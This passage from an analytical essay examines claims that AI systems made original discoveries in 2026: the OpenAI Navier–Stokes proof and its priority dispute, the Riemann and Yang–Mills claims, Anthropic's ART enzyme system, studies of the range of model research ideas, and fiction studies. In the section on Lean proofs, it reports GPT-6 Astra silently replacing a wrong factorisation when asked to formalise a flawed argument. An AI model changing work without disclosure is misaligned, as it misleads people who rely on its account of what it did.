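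Blumberg's objection is a good argument against the claim that the Jacobian result shows deep mathematical insight, but it doesn't support the view that models can only restate what is already known. A true statement that nobody knew is not a restatement, even if the model found it by trial and error. Blumberg also expected AI to succeed at such a task, which is inconsistent with that view. The distinction between counterexamples and proofs also does little to weaken the unit-distance result, because that counterexample came with a proof that needed ideas from another field.

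### Navier–Stokes and unpublished work

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that blow-up can happen. It released a written proof and a Lean version.

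OpenAI disclosed some of the effort involved. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that work began on 1 September and that about 10,000 agents took part, at a cost in the "millions of dollars". The model had also been working on other Millennium problems. The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle* says the solution took around three days and would have cost a customer about $15 million. These figures show the scale of the attempt but don't give a success rate, because the 10,000 agents were working together rather than making independent attempts.

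#### The dispute

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had used language models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, for almost a year on questions closely related to the problem OpenAI was working on. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that they had proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, when an outside force pushes on the fluid. They published hours before OpenAI's announcement.

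Buckmaster says the pair had also made significant progress on Navier–Stokes in August. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI's researchers finished the work with a single prompt, which they sent only after rumours of the pair's method had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had followed directions from the pair's unpublished work, though The Week notes that neither man has directly accused the company of wrongdoing.

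OpenAI denies having seen the work. It admits that rumours prompted the project, but says it heard only that two Millennium problems had been solved and learned later that the rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes resembles the pair's, but its method for Euler is different. A leak could explain the resemblance, but so could a published source that both groups drew on. The Dreamers, a little-known website, traces the pair's approach to a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and says that Tao credits them with the underlying strategy.

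The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats OpenAI's later offer to recognise the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem as suggestive, because a company rarely makes such an offer if it thinks an allegation is baseless. The offer is weak evidence of a leak, since the pair published first on that problem and OpenAI had reason to acknowledge them whether or not anything leaked.

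#### Why a leak would matter for one question only

A proof is correct if each step follows from the earlier ones, wherever the steps came from. If someone at OpenAI had given the model a stolen draft, Lean would still accept the resulting proof, and mathematicians could still use the theorem.

How original the result is depends on what the model started with. A rumour that somebody had solved a famous problem would mostly affect which problem OpenAI chose and how long it kept trying. Knowing that the answer was blow-up would save the model from trying to prove the opposite. Knowing the central method would help much more, and if the model had a nearly complete argument, it only filled in details. Because Buckmaster and Alpöge had used language models themselves, even an idea taken from their work might partly have come from a model, but nobody outside their collaboration can tell how much.

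The two sides have not published dated drafts, the prompt, or the logs of the agents that found the main steps, all of which could narrow the dispute. OpenAI's access records, which are also not public, would help show whether anyone had opened the pair's private Codex sessions.

#### The written proof and the Lean proof

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 6 October 2026) showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its paper. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives using derivatives up to four orders higher. The closest Lean version needs derivatives up to five orders higher because it uses a different infinite series. A later bound on the fluid's pressure has an extra quantity in Lean and a substantially different proof.

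An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument without warning. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, based on the wrong factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this corrected proof, but the original was still wrong.

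The mismatch therefore means that the Lean code can support the theorem but not the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the existence claim is correct, but the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

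### Claims from the autumn of 2026

Two months after the Navier–Stokes announcement, similar questions arose about another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics. The first half of the problem is to show that the theory is mathematically consistent, and OpenAI announced a proof of this on 26 October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean code corresponds to this half of the problem. The company had still not shared the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists do not claim to understand fully. The argument builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so its methods are partly known, but nobody had completed the proof before.

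On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes his unusually specific account. He says he chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. If the proof holds, the work is evidence of originality in a collaboration, but outsiders can't separate the two contributions without the full conversation.

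Hindustan Times has published conflicting accounts of whether the Riemann proof has been checked. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, but the newspaper's other article says that nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the Lean statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

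The same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force on the fluid. This is more than the prize problem requires, since its official wording allows such a force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and as of late November nobody outside the team had checked it.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "none known" means that nobody has publicly identified a source, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

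| Case | Correct, and who checked | Prior work found | Answer in the training data or prompt | Attempts | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, cap set (2023) | Yes; direct computation | Smaller sets | None known | About a million samples | Search program and scoring |
| AlphaEvolve, 4 × 4 matrices (2025) | Yes; direct computation | 46 multiplications if entries commute | None known | Unknown for this result; over 50 problems in all | Problem set-up and scoring |
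| AlphaEvolve, kissing number (2025) | Yes; direct computation | 592 spheres | None known | Unknown for this result; over 50 problems in all | Problem set-up and scoring |
| Erdős problem 728 (January 2026) | Yes; Lean | Similar results and proofs | Similar methods available; full answer unknown | At least two; total unknown | Clarified statement, feedback |
| Erdős problem 1196 (April 2026) | Yes; Lean and specialists | No earlier proof known | None known | Unknown | Choice of problem; experts rewrote the proof |
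| Unit distance (May 2026) | Yes; outside mathematicians | Known techniques, no earlier disproof known | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jacobian conjecture (July 2026) | Yes; by hand and in Isabelle | Possible precursor by Vitushkin | None known; prompt unpublished | Unknown | Question and encouragement; hints unknown |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI (September 2026) | Lean proof probably; written proof unsettled | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy; related work by Buckmaster and Alpöge | Disputed | About 10,000 agents; number of runs unknown | Choice of problems after rumours; rest disputed |
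| Yang–Mills existence (October 2026) | Lean statement checked by five physicists | Balaban's techniques | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Probably; accounts of outside checks conflict | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Alpöge chose the approach and steered |
| Navier–Stokes without force (November 2026) | Unknown; no outside check | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

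## Claims in laboratory science, research ideas and prose

The people who run an experiment to test a biological hypothesis often know more about the answer than they have published. This makes it easy to confuse who proposed the hypothesis, who confirmed it and where the idea came from. In two prominent cases where an AI system is claimed to have made a discovery in biology, a university group had already reached the same conclusion, or says it had, but had not yet published it.

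### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025, Google announced AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested it on a question his group had already answered in unpublished experiments.

The group studies cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that travel between bacteria in particles resembling phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A cf-PICI has the genes for the particle's shell but not for the tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most phages infect only a few kinds of bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same cf-PICIs turned up in different species. The group found in experiments that the shells can combine with tails from various phages. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so cf-PICIs can reach different species by using different tails.

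AI co-scientist returned a ranked list of hypotheses in two days. The top hypothesis was that cf-PICIs reach more species by combining with tails from diverse phages. Penadés told the BBC that he had e-mailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

However, the main idea was in the system's input. Penadés had supplied the group's 2023 paper, whose title already states that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the group had at first thought cf-PICIs could only take tails from phages in the same cell, and later learned that they can also pick up loose tails outside it. The system either reasoned past this assumption or never took it into account. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

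The hypothesis was correct, and the group ran its experiments before the AI made its suggestion, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit. The group already had the hypothesis, so it was not historically new. The complete answer was very probably absent from the training data, but "they steal tails from phages of other species" is a short step from "they steal tails", especially when the question mentions other species. The case is evidence that a model can draw an unpublished conclusion from published premises, which a strict version of the "can only restate" view rules out. It is weak evidence of originality, because the conclusion was so close to the premises.

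News reports compared the system's two days with the group's ten years. Those years included experiments, which the system did not do, and earlier findings about cf-PICIs, which it received in the prompt.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic announced a biological discovery on 23 September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, and wrote that Claude had made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude found a row of regularly spaced DNA repeats near the gene for one of these enzymes. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system used in gene-editing tools, contains a similar row.

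*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours, narrowed them down to about 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 for detailed reports. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the instructions directed the agents to undescribed genes beside the enzyme but did not mention repeats. One agent sent another to examine the DNA next to an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent read the raw sequence of letters, spotted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and compared them with known systems and the literature.

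The enzyme was already known. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic credits Claude only with being the first to recognise other parts of the system, including the repeats and an additional protein of unknown function. The company calls the whole system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Experiments have confirmed only part of the claim. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists reanalysed data from a 2022 study of a phage infection and found that the repeats give rise to many short RNA molecules. They detected such molecules again after putting the repeat region into the bacterium *E. coli*. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these molecules, and the system's function is unknown. Its resemblance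 to CRISPR is limited, since ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins and the gaps between its repeats are several times longer. The evidence supports the existence of the structure in phage DNA, but does not yet show that it can be used for gene editing.

#### Four years of unpublished work

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his unpublished research described the same system. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (Irish Times, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports his account that his group had worked on the system for four years and shared its research with Claude. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders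 and e-mails with collaborators. His group had identified the sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons".

Mestre does not claim to have proof that Anthropic took his work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him on two possible explanations: either the model's training data included information about his research, or people directed the search much more than the announcement suggests. He finds the second more plausible. Anthropic denies using his work but, according to The Irish Times, has not disclosed the exact prompts.

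A third explanation is that Claude found the repeats independently. elDiarioAR argues that Claude could only have got Mestre's results from his private files, but the DNA was in public databases, where anyone could have noticed the pattern. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), Anthropic's own paper on the work, reports that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the sequence. It also traces this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it more likely that Claude worked from the data, but a transcript cannot show whether something Claude had learned in training made it look more closely.

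Mestre also interprets the system differently from Claude. He classifies it as a kind of retron, a known type of reverse transcriptase system that makes DNA from an RNA template, and says it doesn't resemble CRISPR at all. If Claude had memorised his manuscript, its report would probably describe retrons rather than emphasise the likeness to CRISPR. This is only weak evidence against a leak, because a model may retain part of a document without its conclusions.

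The human hint about neighbouring genes was useful, since ART has one. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scripps News that leading experts had guided the agents. In a blog post, he noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed that the model had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data. Both are probably right, because experts can choose a promising place to search without knowing what is there.

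Anthropic could test the leak hypothesis by repeating the search with the original prompts on a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded his drafts. If that model also found the repeats, his files were not necessary for the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret because older models are usually weaker.

If dated drafts confirm Mestre's account, ART was not new to history when Anthropic announced it, and was new only to the model even if the model found it independently. A literature search could not have revealed Mestre's work, but asking specialists might have, since experts who knew his work alerted him to the announcement.

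### Measuring thousands of ideas at once

A biological claim usually concerns one hypothesis, and studies of research ideas also tend to score proposals one at a time, as Si and colleagues did. Such scores cannot show whether a model keeps producing the same idea. A reviewer may find one proposal to combine two methods novel, but will notice the formula after reading fifty of them.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared whole collections of human and model ideas. They took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and from *Nature Communications*, a journal covering many natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed a new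 idea with a motivation and a method.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, assigned each idea one of seven types of motivation, such as an unexplained result or a risk of failure, and one of seven types of method, such as a formal derivation or a new measurement. Its labels agreed well with the judgements of two of the researchers on 150 papers (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was at least 0.81). To measure how evenly a collection is spread over the types, Chen and colleagues used normalised entropy,

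H = −(1 / log₂ 7) Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each type. H is 1 if all seven types are equally common and 0 if every idea belongs to the same type.

| Measure | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: synthesis or unification | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Spread of motivations (H) | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Spread of methods (H) | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

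At these rates, two ideas drawn at random from one model would both be about connecting separate lines of work 22% to 41% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for two human papers.

A closer analysis of two models found that the main action was to "integrate" something in 34% of their ideas, compared with 2% of human ideas. Replacing one part of an existing method was the main action in 9% of human ideas and 1% of the models' ideas. Giving the models summaries of the full papers did not bring them closer to the human pattern, and letting them reason at length before answering widened the gap. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 50% to 71%.

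A model's ideas can be good individually but cover a narrow range. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals scored slightly better than the human papers on specificity and on avoiding stock phrases, yet at least 35% of them would have needed a different motivation label to match the human distribution. Evaluators who judged the proposals one at a time could easily have missed this difference.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The human ideas had been through months of work and peer review, whereas the models' ideas were first attempts. The models also received a handful of papers and an instruction to find gaps across them, which encourages them to connect the papers. Chen and colleagues report that other wordings of the prompt gave the same pattern, but giving human researchers the same abstracts and instruction would be a better control. Contamination is unlikely to explain the result,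 because training on the original papers would have made the models' ideas more like the human ones.

The study is good evidence of how often models propose one kind of idea. It cannot show whether any particular idea is new, because the labels describe an idea's form and nobody searched for earlier versions. Connecting two separate fields can also be highly original, as the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture showed.

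### Fiction before expert readers

The strongest recent comparison of model and professional fiction is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. Writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes competed with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at writing passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, most of them not experts, compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

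When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. An odds ratio below 1 favours the human writers, and the ratios were 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 for quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, and the experts' preference reversed, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. Software that detects AI text flagged 97% of the passages produced by prompting alone but only 3% of those produced after the further training. Readers' preferences seem to have changed largely because the new passages had fewer clichés and other features typical of AI text.

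The study is impressive evidence that a model can write short literary passages that experts like, but it measured imitation and quality, not originality. The task was to sound like a particular author, so a writer who invented a new style would have failed it. The model was also deliberately trained on the books it was meant to imitate, and no specialist searched those books for the source of a passage's images or events.

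*Pron vs Prompt* (2024), an older study by Guillermo Marco, Julio Gonzalo and colleagues, did ask experts about originality. It compared GPT-4 with the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Each proposed 30 titles and wrote synopses for all 60. Literary critics and scholars then gave 5,400 scores on a scheme based partly on Boden's account of creativity, and Pron scored much higher. GPT-4 did better with Pron's titles than with its own, so some of the originality in its synopses probably came from him. The study covered only one writer and one model from 2023, and the scores again depended on what the critics had read.

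Repetition across outputs is a problem in fiction too. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), Weijia Xu and colleagues found that plot elements from a model's story often reappeared when they ran the same model again, while elements from human stories rarely did. An expert who reads only one story per prompt cannot detect this repetition.

Anecdotes about single phrases have the same weakness as scores without a source search. Singal (2025), in *A Chatbot Coined A Phrase I Really Like*, describes how Claude called a medical study "confirmatory research theater" after he gave it his critique of the study. He searched Google for both spellings of the phrase and found nothing. The exact wording may well be new, but it follows the familiar pattern of "security theater", and part of the idea was already in Singal's critique.

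### Why proofs are better evidence than essays

None of these cases passes all five controls. AI co-scientist had the main idea in its input, and ART probably has a predecessor. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, experts who were told to presume copying found no source for two of the AI research proposals, but nobody checked whether the proposals would work. No fiction study described here both uses unselected outputs and searches for their sources.

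Mathematics has stronger cases mainly because software can check proofs. The proof checker Lean accepts any proof in which every step follows, even a strange one. Developers can use this in training by having a model attempt many problems and making the steps that led to correct answers more likely, however unusual they were.

An essay has no such checker. An unusual claim may be an insight or a mistake, and an unusual sentence may be vivid or merely odd. Developers therefore train models on human ratings, or on another model's predictions of those ratings. Raters who can't tell an insight from a mistake will often prefer what they already recognise, so this training probably favours familiar prose. But tuning raised the share of unseen phrases in one of Padmakumar and colleagues' poetry tests.

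An obvious reply is that GPT-5.4, which found the proof for Erdős problem 1196, uses the same weights to write essays. An original proof therefore refutes the general view that models can only restate. Someone who accepts the proof but denies that the model could ever write an original essay needs a reason specific to prose.

The missing checker is such a reason, but it supports a claim about how often models write original prose, not about whether they can. An ability that developers strengthened by rewarding correct proofs may appear less often in work where they rewarded nothing similar. People's abilities are also uneven, and a mathematician's theorems don't show that their short stories are original. The mathematical results make original prose from the same model more plausible, but they are not evidence that any particular story or essay is original.

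### A test for prose

A study could settle much of this by combining controls that researchers have so far used separately. The organisers would write new prompts for short stories and essays and give each prompt to one professional writer and one model. The writer would have two weeks and a normal fee. The model could revise its text within a fixed limit on computing, but without human feedback. Each would submit one text per prompt. If there were several finished outputs, the organisers should select one at random. They would then publish all the prompts and submissions.

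Specialists in the relevant genre or subject would then search for sources. They would receive human and model texts mixed together. They would have the same time for each text, say three hours, and could search the full text of books as well as the web. For each text, they would name the closest earlier work they could find and describe what the new text adds in plot, argument, imagery and form. Two other specialists, who are not told who wrote the text, would compare it with that earlier work and decide whether the overlap is substantial. The Creativity Index measures only overlap in wording, so it would miss a copied plot.

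A separate panel would judge quality. The main result would be the shares of human and model texts that reach a quality threshold set in advance and have no close predecessor.

Hiding who or what wrote each text is harder here than in studies of research proposals, because rewriting every text in one style would remove part of what the readers are supposed to judge. The organisers could instead ask the specialists afterwards which texts they thought a machine had written, and check whether they had searched those texts more thoroughly or judged them more severely.

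To measure how often the specialists find a source, the organisers would add texts that deliberately retell obscure works. If the specialists find the source for 70% of these and report a close predecessor for 35% of the model's texts, then about 50% of the model's texts have one (0.35/0.7), provided the specialists report no false matches and the model's sources are about as easy to find. The organisers would correct the share for human texts in the same way. The correction would fail if the model's sources are mostly harder to recognise than those of the planted texts, so some retellings would need to be well disguised.

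The study would be large but feasible. If 50% of the human texts and 30% of the model texts met the standard, about 93 independent texts of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If two specialists each spent three hours searching on each of the 186 texts, the searches would take about 1,100 hours. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% would require about 390 texts of each kind and some 4,700 hours of searching.
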